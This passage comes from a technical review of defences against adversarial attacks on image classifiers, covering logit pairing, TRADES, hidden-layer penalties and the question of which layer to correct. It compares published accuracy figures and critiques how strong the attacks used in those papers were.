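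Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network released with the method's code. It classified 0.6% of images correctly when the attack aimed at a chosen class and 0.1% when any wrong class counted as success. The attack needed more steps than against an undefended network, but accuracy fell to roughly 0% for both. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the loss around some images was bumpier, which slows attacks that follow the gradient. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

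That network wasn't a fair sample of the method either. As Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out, its classification loss used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining the penalty with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested several combinations on three datasets, with 1,000 test images each. The table gives the accuracy under their strongest attack, at a budget of 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for the others. (Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and its attacks aimed at a chosen class.)

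| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 5.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean images, plus adversarial logit pairing | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus adversarial logit pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
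| The same, plus adversarial logit pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, from the same paper by Kannan and colleagues, take less computation and in effect test the loopholes directly. Clean logit pairing uses no adversarial images. It penalises the distance between the logits of two random clean images, usually of different classes, which pushes the logits towards collapse. Logit squeezing shrinks the logits by penalising their size. Kannan and colleagues were surprised to find that clean logit pairing seemed to make networks highly robust on MNIST and SVHN.

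Mosbach and colleagues also measured high accuracy on MNIST under PGD with its usual settings, 62.4% for clean logit pairing and 70.6% for logit squeezing. Their strongest attack reduced these to 4.1% and 5.0%. They attribute the difference to the many local peaks in the loss around each image, where an attack can get stuck.

Comparing PGD with a black-box attack would have given reason to doubt the squeezed network's apparent robustness. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under ordinary PGD. For a network trained only on attacked images, the gap between the two attacks was just 2.3 percentage points.

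Adversarial logit pairing also puts some pressure on the network to shrink its logits, because halving them all cuts the penalty to a quarter. But it did more than shrink them. Networks trained with pairing and a classification loss on clean images only were about as robust as adversarially trained ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the method failed on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues are not sure that these gains are real, since pairing also distorts the loss surface and an even stronger attack might remove them.

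### Penalising the output probabilities

TRADES, a training method from 2019, also combines a classification loss on clean images with a penalty on the outputs. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, explain that it compares the probabilities for the clean and adversarial images. They use a similar loss, which with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ reads

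$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_j p_j(x) \ln\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')},$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the network gives class $j$. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if both images get the same probabilities and grows as they move apart.

The choice between logits and probabilities makes a difference. Take the horse with logits of 6.0 for horse and 4.5 for deer, and ignore the other classes. The attack changes the logits to 4.2 and 4.9, and the network answers "deer". Now compare this with a harmless change that lowers both logits by 2, to 4.0 and 2.5:

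| Change | Logits (horse, deer) | Prediction | Squared logit distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4.2, 4.9 | Deer | 3.4 | 0.50 |
| Equal shift | 4.0, 2.5 | Horse | 8.0 | 0 |

Logit pairing penalises the harmless change, which adds the same number to every logit, more than twice as heavily as the change that causes an error. The harmless change doesn't affect the KL penalty because it leaves the probabilities the same.

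The KL penalty also closes the easiest loophole, which is to shrink a hidden layer and enlarge the next layer's weights. This doesn't change the probabilities, so it can't lower the penalty. A network could lower the penalty by giving all classes nearly equal probabilities for every image, but its classification loss on clean images would rise. However, the penalty doesn't directly limit the hidden layers, so clean and adversarial representations can diverge by any amount as long as the final probabilities agree.

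Madaan and colleagues compared TRADES with adversarial training, using a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. TRADES had higher accuracy under PGD (52.08% versus 49.85%) but lower accuracy on clean images (80.33% versus 87.50%).

The effect of such a penalty depends heavily on the rest of the training. Gowda and colleagues start from a network with standard training and use the KL penalty, but update only the weights they judge most important for clean and attacked images. They also steady the training with a slowly changing average of earlier weights. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, this beat TRADES by 2.5% under PGD. They add that TRADES still suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls if adversarial training runs too long. Evidently, the penalty can be low on training images without being low on new ones.

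### Penalising the hidden layers

Vulnerability suppression, the method of Madaan and colleagues, comes closest to testing their conjecture that distorted hidden features are the main cause of the problem. It adds $\lambda V$ to the classification loss on clean and attacked images, where $V$ is their vulnerability score, the average absolute change over all hidden features. They combine it with pruning, which learns an on-off switch for each channel. To measure what each part contributes, they trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty and with and without pruning:

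| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Divergence $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| With the penalty | 87.44% | 51.52% | 0.024 |
| With pruning | 88.36% | 55.63% | 0.022 |
| With both | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.016 |

The penalty halves the divergence but raises robust accuracy by only 1.67 percentage points. The gain is probably real, since the standard deviation over five runs was 0.9 points without the penalty and 0.4 with it. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 0.99 points, about the same as the variation between runs.

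Pruning reduces the divergence to 0.022, almost the same level as with the penalty, but raises robustness by 5.78 points. The two networks differ in robustness by more than four points despite their similar divergence, so the amount of divergence doesn't determine robustness. Adding the penalty to the pruned network contributes only another 0.58 points.

One reason may be that the switches learn by minimising the loss on attacked images, and their objective does not include the divergence. The starting point may also matter, because Madaan and colleagues prune networks that have already had standard training. In the same experiments, adversarial training from a pretrained network reached 52.25% without the penalty or pruning, slightly more than with the penalty.

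The divergence scores are also hard to interpret. This VGG-16 uses batch normalisation, so training could have halved the score in most layers simply by shrinking the activations.

The score for the pruned networks counts removed features as zero. The full method removes about 77% of the units. If it removes them evenly across the layers, the surviving features must change by about 0.07 to 0.08 on average, more than the 0.050 in the unpruned network. On this estimate, the score is low because of the missing features, and the remaining ones are no more stable than before.

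The published scores for the full method are also inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, the main results give 0.019, but the comparison above gives 0.016. The main results list 0.016 for black-box attacks, so someone may have copied the wrong number. That can't explain the MNIST scores, which are 0.017 in the main results and 0.011 in the comparison, because the main results don't list 0.011 for either attack. The discrepancies don't change the ranking, but they are as large as some of the differences between methods.

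A more serious problem is that the attack seems weak. The network with standard training still classified 13.79% of images correctly under PGD at a budget of 0.03. Zhang and colleagues got 0.1% from a VGG-16 with standard training at almost the same budget, using fewer steps. Madaan and colleagues also ran longer attacks, but their network with standard training still had 11.76% accuracy after 100 steps and 13.68% after 1,000, although a sound attack should not become weaker with more steps.

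The accuracy of Madaan and colleagues' own method also hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 attack steps, and they conclude that more effort would not help an attacker. But the undefended network's accuracy levelled off too, and it was still far higher than when other researchers attacked such networks.

They have better evidence against gradient masking. Their method makes the loss around an image smoother, and attacks transferred from another network left accuracy at 71.44%, compared with 56.21% under PGD. This makes it unlikely that gradient masking explains the robustness, but it does not show how much a stronger attack would lower accuracy. The WideResNet mentioned at the start lost almost nine points between PGD and AutoAttack, so a gain of 1.67 points could easily disappear.

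Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise only the features that matter. Their method, sensitive neuron stabilizing, takes the tenth of the channels that change most in a network with standard training and penalises the changes in those channels alone. It applies this to the last six convolutions of a VGG-16, on top of training with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. For comparison, they also penalised all the channels, or a random tenth of them:

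| Penalty on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No channels | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| A random tenth | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All channels | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| The most sensitive tenth | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Penalising all channels adds only 0.5 points, while penalising just the sensitive tenth adds 2.2, which suggests that keeping the representations close isn't enough. Part of the reason could be that, with the same $\lambda$, a sum over ten times as many channels takes more weight away from the classification loss. But that can't explain why penalising a random tenth, which has as many channels as the sensitive tenth, leaves the network less robust than no penalty at all. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stabilising the wrong channels adds meaningless gradients to training.

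Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain. NAttack, a black-box attack, reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%, but the defended networks kept 44.5% with the selective penalty and 42.6% without it. PGD, which uses the network's gradients, lowered accuracy further on both defended networks, as expected if gradients are not masked. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the selective penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%. These gains are consistent but small, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

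### Pushing the classes apart

The penalties above, apart from the denoiser's, pull representations together and rely on the classification loss to keep the classes separate. Metric learning uses a single term to pull images of the same class together and push images of different classes apart, so that term directly penalizes a network whose representations collapse.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, apply this idea to the last hidden layer. They attack images to move them as far as possible from their own class and towards other classes, then train the network to reverse this. They aim for what they call alignment, where any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes.

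Suppose that the representations of two images are never more than 3 apart if the images belong to the same class, and always at least 4 apart if they belong to different classes. The training image nearest to any test image then belongs to the correct class. Dividing every representation by ten also divides these distances by ten, so shrinking the representations does not help make distances within a class smaller than distances between classes.

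Raw photographs are far from meeting the condition that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes. Park and colleagues measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least 0.211 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, but images of the same class can be 1.0 apart. A picture of a horse can therefore be far enough from every other class to be safe from small perturbations, and still be nearer to a truck than to any horse in the training set.

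Alignment is a different goal from low representation divergence. An attacked photograph of a horse can be represented close to a different horse and far from its own clean version without violating alignment. Alignment is a more sensible target because the prediction depends on which side of the decision boundary the representation falls on, not on how far it has moved.

Park and colleagues report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods that combined adversarial and contrastive training. Those methods are fairly easy to beat, since many learn without labels and, like the network described earlier, may be weak against attacks on the classifier. Clean accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, by 1.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.91 points on CIFAR-100. Alignment accounts for only part of Park and colleagues' best results, which also relied on TRADES and extra training images generated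 by a diffusion model.

### What a penalty adds to adversarial training

A penalty can look effective just because the network it is compared with is weak. The most useful comparisons therefore use the same adversarial training with and without the penalty. The table shows how much adding the penalty changes robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Penalty | Images in the classification loss | Change | Test |
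|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing | Attacked only | MNIST −2.3, CIFAR-10 −0.3, Tiny ImageNet +0.2 | Mosbach and colleagues, strongest PGD |
| Logit pairing | Half clean, half attacked | MNIST +1.7, CIFAR-10 +3.2, Tiny ImageNet +4.1 | Mosbach and colleagues, strongest PGD |
| Logit pairing | Half clean, half attacked | CIFAR-10 −0.9, ImageNet (200 classes) −0.2 | Zhang and colleagues, PGD |
| Sensitive neuron stabilizing | Half clean, half attacked | CIFAR-10 +2.2, ImageNet (200 classes) +1.6 | Zhang and colleagues, PGD |
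| Vulnerability suppression | Clean and attacked | MNIST +2.3, CIFAR-10 +1.7, CIFAR-100 +1.0 | Madaan and colleagues, PGD |

All the clear gains come from networks whose classification loss also used clean images. When Mosbach and colleagues trained on attacked images only, pairing made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, and the MNIST network may have become slightly less robust. With 1,000 test images, chance can shift each accuracy by about one percentage point, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points are too small to distinguish from chance.

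A likely explanation is that clean images take up part of the classification loss, leaving less of it for attacked images, and the penalty partly makes up for this. On Tiny ImageNet, pairing raised accuracy on attacked images from 9.4% to 13.5% for a network trained on half clean and half attacked images. Training on attacked images alone achieved 16.3%.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation less well, because the half-clean network with pairing was more robust than the one trained only on attacked images (10.5% against 6.7%). But pairing did just as well on CIFAR-10 when the classification loss used no attacked images (10.7%). The penalty seems to substitute for the classification loss on attacked images, as it does in TRADES, so using both adds little benefit.

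The gains from the hidden-layer penalties may have the same cause, since Madaan et al. and Zhang et al. both mixed clean images into their baselines. Neither paper tested the penalty with attacked images only. For a network that already trains only on attacked images, the best estimate of the penalty's gain under a strong attack is close to zero, and two percentage points would be a good result. Larger networks and more training data have helped far more, and account for much of the rise from 44% to 74% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

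## Does it matter which layer is corrected?

The choice of layer matters, but the best layer depends on the kind of correction. In classifiers for small images, adversarially training the early layers produces most of the robustness, while adversarially training only the late layers produces little or none. Once the whole network has been adversarially trained, further gains seem to come more easily from correcting a fairly deep layer.

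The evidence for correcting the late layers comes mostly from the CKA comparisons described earlier, in which clean and adversarial representations became more similar as training budgets grew, especially near the output. But training had changed every layer of those networks at once, so the comparisons can't show which layers needed to change. Finding that out requires retraining, perturbing or rebuilding some layers while leaving the others alone.

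### Retraining part of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules, cutting them wherever the network reduces the size of its grids. They trained a whole network, either on clean images or adversarially. Then they reset all the modules before or after a chosen cut, retrained those modules in the opposite way, and kept the rest frozen. They tested the results with 200 steps of PGD at 8/255. The outcome on CIFAR-10 depended on how the early modules had last been trained:

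| Original training | Modules retrained | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Early | Adversarial | Robust |
| Standard | Late | Adversarial | Vulnerable |
| Adversarial | Early | Standard | Vulnerable |
| Adversarial | Late | Standard | Robust |

Retraining just the first two modules on clean images removed a network's robustness but hardly affected its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel varied how many of a ResNet-18's layers had adversarial training, starting from the first and adding one at a time. Robustness rose with each added layer and levelled off after the first seven. The first layer brought the largest gain, but no single layer was enough. They also tried every combination of modules, and none made up for early modules without adversarial training.

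The early modules are decisive even though they are small. The first convolution and first stage of a ResNet-18 hold less than 2% of its roughly 11 million weights.

A more likely reason is that the late modules receive representations that the attack has already mixed up. Suppose a horse and a deer have representations 4 apart at the cut, and an attack on either image can move its representation to any point within 2.5. The two regions overlap, and a point in the overlap could come from either animal, so no later layer can classify both correctly. If adversarial training of the early modules cuts the attack's reach to 1, the regions are 2 apart and a later layer can separate them. In a real network the regions have irregular shapes and may not overlap at all, but they can still be too entangled for the late modules to separate.

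The pattern is weaker for larger images. The later modules mattered more on Imagenette, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. On the full ImageNet, the third, fourth and fifth modules of a ResNet-50 also mattered a lot. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger objects require layers that cover more of the picture, and that the early modules have too few weights for such a large dataset. The ImageNet networks were also trained differently, with single-step attacks and a budget of 4/255. Siddiqui and Breuel's conclusion that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient therefore fits CIFAR-10 much better than ImageNet.

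Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the features themselves. They took the channel values at 100 random positions in a ResNet-50 for each of 1,000 images, and mapped the clean and attacked values together with t-SNE. In the network with standard training, the two distributions already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the first layers hardly react to an attack. The difference probably comes from comparing single positions instead of whole images. In a patch of plain sky, a clean photograph produces nearly the same features everywhere, so even a faint adversarial texture produces unusual features. But the same texture adds little to the distance between two whole photographs. In the maps, clean and attacked features did not overlap even where they probably came from backgrounds.

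After adversarial training, the distributions of clean and attacked features nearly coincided at every block, but attacks still succeeded on many images. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that these remaining attacks turn one normal-looking set of features into another. A defence could therefore match the two distributions perfectly and still leave the features of individual attacked images far from their clean versions.

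### Tracing the errors to particular layers

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to measure how much each layer contributes to the errors without retraining any of them. For every layer, they trained a generator that turns a representation into a realistic image showing how the classifier would interpret it. They then gave the network attacked images, generated a new image from each one's representation at a given layer, and classified the new image. If the label was still correct, the attack had not yet changed the class by that layer. They define a layer's vulnerability as the drop in accuracy on these generated images from the previous layer to that one.

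The table shows the accuracy for a network with four convolutions and three fully connected layers, trained on MNIST and attacked with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3:

| Training | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Full 1 | Full 2 | Full 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.6% | 26.3% | 21.6% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 95.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 92.6% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 89.5% |

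By this measure, the first two convolutions account for about three-quarters of the errors in the standard network. The first convolution is also the largest single source of errors in the adversarially trained network.

These figures may exaggerate the role of the early layers. Each generator is also a deep network, so the perturbation can mislead it as well as the classifier. The first layer's representation has had little processing, so the generator has to do most of the recognition, and the method attributes the generator's errors to that layer. The perturbation budget of 0.3 is also large, which makes damage in the early layers more likely.

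Zheng and colleagues attribute the layers' vulnerability to lost information. The second and fourth convolutions include max pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values and discards the rest. The attack changed which value was largest in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling step and 18.1% at the second.

They therefore tried average pooling, which replaces the four values with their mean. An attack that adds 1 to the largest value raises the output by 1 under max pooling, but by only 0.25 under average pooling. More generally, average pooling over separate groups of four at least halves the Euclidean length of any perturbation, while max pooling may leave the length unchanged.

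With adversarial training, average pooling raised MNIST accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 81.98% to 87.48%. The gains on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps were smaller, from 46.97% to 48.25% for a VGG-16 and from 53.08% to 54.68% for a WideResNet. These results compare whole networks with one kind of pooling or the other, so they support a change of pooling in general but don't show where in the network it helps.

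### Perturbing hidden layers during training

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs only the image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, instead leave the image clean and add adversarial noise inside the network. If $r_l$ is the noise at layer $l$, the next layer receives $z_l + r_l$ in place of $z_l$. They update the noise with

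$$r_l \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,r_l + \frac{s}{k}\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|},$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, $s$ is the size of the noise, $k$ is the number of updates for each batch, and $\eta$ makes older noise fade. Training already computes $g_l$ in order to adjust the weights, so the noise adds little cost.

Researchers trained several VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with noise in different layers to find the best place to add it. Robustness improved as they extended the noise from the first layer to the first four, but fell when they extended it further. When they perturbed one layer at a time, networks were less robust the deeper that layer was. They concluded that shallow layers are more critical to robustness.

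This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiments. The only attack in these comparisons was FGSM. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise had the same size in every layer, although the same amount can be trivial in a layer with large activations and overwhelming in one with small activations. The attacker changes the image, so noise in the first layer resembles the attack more closely than noise in the tenth does, and training with first-layer noise may simply prepare the network better for the attack.

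They also argue mathematically that noise in an early layer passes through more weight matrices, so the upper limit on its effect at the output contains more factors. But extra factors raise the limit only if the layers stretch the noise. If the layers shrink it, early noise has less effect than late noise.

Liu and colleagues tested the final method, with noise in the first four layers, under PGD at 8/255:

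| Training of the VGG-16 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Hidden noise only | 91.7% | 28.9% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| PGD adversarial training and hidden noise | 82.0% | 44.3% |
| TRADES | 83.2% | 47.6% |
| TRADES and hidden noise | 82.1% | 49.8% |

Adding noise to hidden layers keeps clean accuracy high, but it is a poor replacement for training on attacked images. When combined with that training, the noise adds two or three percentage points, about as much as the divergence penalties did in the papers that introduced them.

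In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarially trained networks are also robust at their hidden layers. They treated the layers after a chosen hidden layer as a classifier and ran PGD directly on that layer's representation. To choose a realistic budget, they attacked the test images, recorded the largest change in any feature at that layer for each image, and set the budget in proportion to the average of these changes.

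On every dataset, the later part of the network was less robust than the whole network. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper but recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

The test gives the attacker more freedom than a real attack on the image does. Suppose a layer has 100 features, and attacking the image changes one of them by 0.5 and the others by 0.05 each. This shift has a Euclidean length of about 0.7. If the budget is 0.5 per feature, the attacker may change all 100 by 0.5, in any combination of signs, which gives a shift of length 5. Many such shifts do not correspond to any permitted change to the image.

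Even so, hidden attacks turned out to be useful for training. Latent adversarial training, as Kumari and colleagues call their method, minimises

$$\omega\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) + (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}\big(g_l(z_l(x) + r),\, y\big),$$

where $g_l$ is the part of the network after layer $l$, $r$ is the perturbation that PGD finds at that layer, and $\omega$ is 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The loss doesn't ask for similar representations. It only asks the later layers to give the correct label when an attack has displaced the representation.

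They applied the method for one to five passes through the training data, and compared it with the same amount of additional adversarial training, with and without random noise in the hidden layer. The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | With random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
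| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

The gain of nearly seven points on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the gains from the divergence penalties. Random noise made little difference on most datasets, so the benefit depends on finding a harmful direction. Clean accuracy fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, and changed by less than one point on the other datasets.

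The CIFAR-10 network also did better than the baseline under three kinds of black-box attack, which makes it less likely that gradient masking explains its robustness. But Kumari and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which appeared later, and accuracy under PGD alone can overstate robustness by several percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, the method worked better when applied to deeper layers, up to a point near the end of the network where the trend reversed. Layer 11 was the best of those tested. But the exact choice seems to matter less than this suggests. Picking one of four layers at random for each training step gave 53.50% accuracy under attack, about the same as using the best single layer.

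Liu and colleagues found that correcting early layers worked best, while Kumari and colleagues found that correcting deep layers did, but their networks had been trained differently. A network trained only on clean images needs noise in its first layers to simulate the attack. One that has already trained on attacked images gains less from such noise and more from training on the larger shifts in deeper layers. Kumari and colleagues also scaled the perturbation to each layer, which makes their comparison between layers fairer.

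### Attacks that use the hidden layers

Kumari and colleagues tried to exploit the fragility of the later layers by changing only the image. They found a harmful perturbation of a hidden layer, then searched for a change to the image that would produce it. The attack was about as strong as PGD. It left accuracy at 90.78% on MNIST, compared with 92.52% for PGD, and the two were practically equal on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It worked best when it targeted the first or second layer, although the deeper layers had looked more fragile. Presumably, many of the perturbations that break the deeper layers cannot be produced by changing the image.

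A later attack, LAFEAT, is more successful because its loss combines information from the intermediate layers with the output. In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues compared it with PGD on ResNet-18 networks trained with four kinds of adversarial training. With 100 steps each, LAFEAT lowered accuracy more than PGD in all four cases. Accuracy fell to 37.05% under LAFEAT and 38.75% under PGD for ordinary adversarial training, and to 42.02% and 44.88% for TRADES.

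Jin and colleagues assigned each test image to the nearest class centre at every layer, much as Sun and colleagues did. For clean images, the share of correct assignments rose with depth until it matched the network's accuracy, which they call the clustering effect. The effect also held under PGD, but not under LAFEAT. LAFEAT left more images closest to their own class in the hidden layers than PGD did, yet it caused more errors at the output.

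LAFEAT also shifted the representations less than PGD did, on average, at the last convolution of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. A network can therefore make more mistakes with less divergence, even just before the output. Presumably, less of the shift under LAFEAT is in directions that don't affect the logits.

Jin and colleagues think that adversarial training leaves this gap because its attacks all maximise the same loss. In every layer, the shift PGD causes points, on average, partly along the gradient of that loss. The network learns to withstand such shifts, but is rarely trained on the smaller and better-aimed ones that maximising a different loss would produce.

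Their remedy changes the attack used in training. It looks for a $\delta$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y) - \frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_{l}\big\|z_l(x+\delta) - z_l(x)\big\|,$$

where $n$ is the number of layers included and $\Lambda$ is a random weight. When $\Lambda$ is zero, this is an ordinary attack. When it is large, the attack has to do its damage with little movement. The network also pays a penalty if the representations of a class spread out around their average. Both changes apply only to the last residual block.

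The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without and with this method. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights.

| Network | Basic training | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 38.02% → 42.52% | 37.05% → 43.08% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 43.38% → 43.69% | 42.02% → 45.35% |
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 47.36% → 47.64% | 46.14% → 48.95% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 44.24% → 44.10% | 41.71% → 43.75% |
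| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 47.57% → 48.28% | 45.31% → 49.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AWP | 50.14% → 51.44% | 48.61% → 54.70% |

Under AutoAttack, five of the six changes lie between −0.1 and +1.3 percentage points, while the weakest baseline gains 4.5 points. The gains under LAFEAT are larger because the defence targets that kind of attack, and five of the six defended networks do better under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack. A fair test would need a new attack adapted to the defence.

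The AutoAttack results also look slightly unreliable. AutoAttack should be a stronger attack than PGD, but for the ResNet-18 with AWP it left accuracy at 47.36%, compared with 47.07% for PGD. Jin and colleagues trained without the usual random crops and flips, which may have weakened all the baselines. The experiment also doesn't show that correcting the last block is better than correcting any other, because they tried the method only there.

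### Building the correction into the layers

Another approach is to redesign layers so that they remove some of the perturbation. Xie and colleagues (2019) noticed that attacks produce visibly noisy features in the hidden layers, and they designed a network with denoising blocks at those layers, as Kumari and colleagues describe. These blocks are part of the network, whereas Liao and colleagues placed their denoiser in front of a fixed classifier.

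Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, go further and replace every convolution in a ResNet. An ordinary convolution computes its output $z$ directly from its input $x$. Their layer instead looks for an output from which it could reconstruct the input using only a few patterns from a learned dictionary. It approximately minimises

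$$\frac{\beta}{2}\|x - A^{*}(z)\|_2^2 + \frac{1-\beta}{2}\|x - A^{*}(z)\|_1 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $A^{*}(z)$ is the reconstruction, and the last term keeps most entries of $z$ at or near zero. In the squared term, an error of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 1. In the absolute term it counts only ten times as much, so a few extreme values have less influence on the output. Each layer learns its own balance $\beta$ between the two.

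Earlier versions of such layers used only the squared term. They resisted random noise, but without adversarial training their accuracy fell to about 0.1% or less under PGD. With adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with the earlier layers reached 43.70% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, barely above the 42.14% of an ordinary ResNet-18. The new layers raised this to 52.90% and raised clean accuracy from 80.90% to 83.57%. Adding the new layers to two stronger training methods gained 5.9 points with one and 1.2 with the other.

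A gain of more than ten points from changing the layer type would be remarkable, and it needs an independent test. Hou and colleagues found that attacks made for other networks were weaker against their network than attacks made for it, which is a good sign. But each of their layers runs several steps of an optimisation algorithm, and RobustBench doesn't accept defences that run such a loop at test time, so it can't provide the independent test.

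Hou and colleagues also found that the representations of clean and attacked images differed less across the layers of their network than in the earlier dictionary network, and that this advantage grew with depth. The advantage could grow this way even if every layer contributed equally. For example, if each layer amplified the perturbation 10% less than the corresponding layer in the earlier network, the difference would be 19% smaller after two layers and 79% smaller after fifteen.

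The same problem affects the claim that deep layers are sturdier. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time, starting with the first, and freeze each layer before they move on to the next. Each layer's loss includes the term

$$\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}} - \alpha\right|,$$

where $d_{\text{between}}$ is the average squared distance between representations of different classes, $d_{\text{within}}$ is the same for images of one class, and $\alpha$ is a target slightly above 1. Shrinking the representations leaves this ratio unchanged. A second term rewards correct classification by a temporary, random output layer.

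Networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units were tested on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. When images were classified from each hidden layer separately, accuracy under both FGSM and random noise fell more slowly for the deeper layers. A network of the same kind with ordinary end-to-end training was much less robust.

But the third layer receives its input from two layers that have already drawn each class together, so its robustness reflects three rounds of correction, while the first layer's reflects only one. To isolate the effect of depth, Ren and colleagues would have to correct one layer at a time and train the others normally. A stronger attack than FGSM would also help, because their networks use the tanh function, which is almost flat for large inputs and can make gradients less useful to an attacker.

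### Why early corrections show up late

Suppose an attack starts with a normalised distance of 0.03 and each of ten layers multiplies this by 1.4. The distance is then 0.06 after the second layer and 0.87 after the tenth. Halving the distance at the second layer's output removes only 0.03 there, which would hardly change CKA, but it reduces the final distance from 0.87 to 0.43. Similarity near the output can therefore correlate closely with robustness even if training made the important change near the input.

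In this simple model, halving the distance at the ninth layer would reduce the final distance just as much. Real networks differ because a layer has to shrink the perturbation without shrinking the differences between classes. This is feasible near the image, where the perturbation is still a faint texture, largely independent of the attacker's target class. Sun and colleagues found that attacked images start to move towards a wrong class in the middle of the network. A late layer that suppressed this movement would also suppress some of the features that distinguish a horse from a deer.

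In Siddiqui and Breuel's feature maps, the late features of attacked images looked unlike those of any clean image, which complicates this account. This difference could perhaps be used to detect attacks at a late layer. But detecting an attack doesn't identify the image's correct class, and the difference largely disappears after adversarial training.

To compare layers directly, researchers could take one adversarially trained network and apply the same divergence penalty to a single layer at a time. They would have to adjust the penalty's weight so that it reduces the normalised distance by the same proportion at each layer, then test each version with AutoAttack. None of the experiments above does this. Liu and colleagues perturbed single layers but tested them only with FGSM, Kumari and colleagues compared layers under PGD, and Jin and colleagues used AutoAttack but corrected only the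 last block.

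## Does the same hold for image-text models and language models?

The results are mixed. Training an image-text model to keep its representations of attacked images close to those of the clean images makes it about as robust as adversarial training with labels does, and lowers accuracy on clean images less. Methods that move the representations back at test time have mostly failed against attackers who know about them. In language models, matching the hidden layers reduces one kind of error as much as matching the outputs does, but it is much weaker against jailbreaks.

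### One encoder behind many systems

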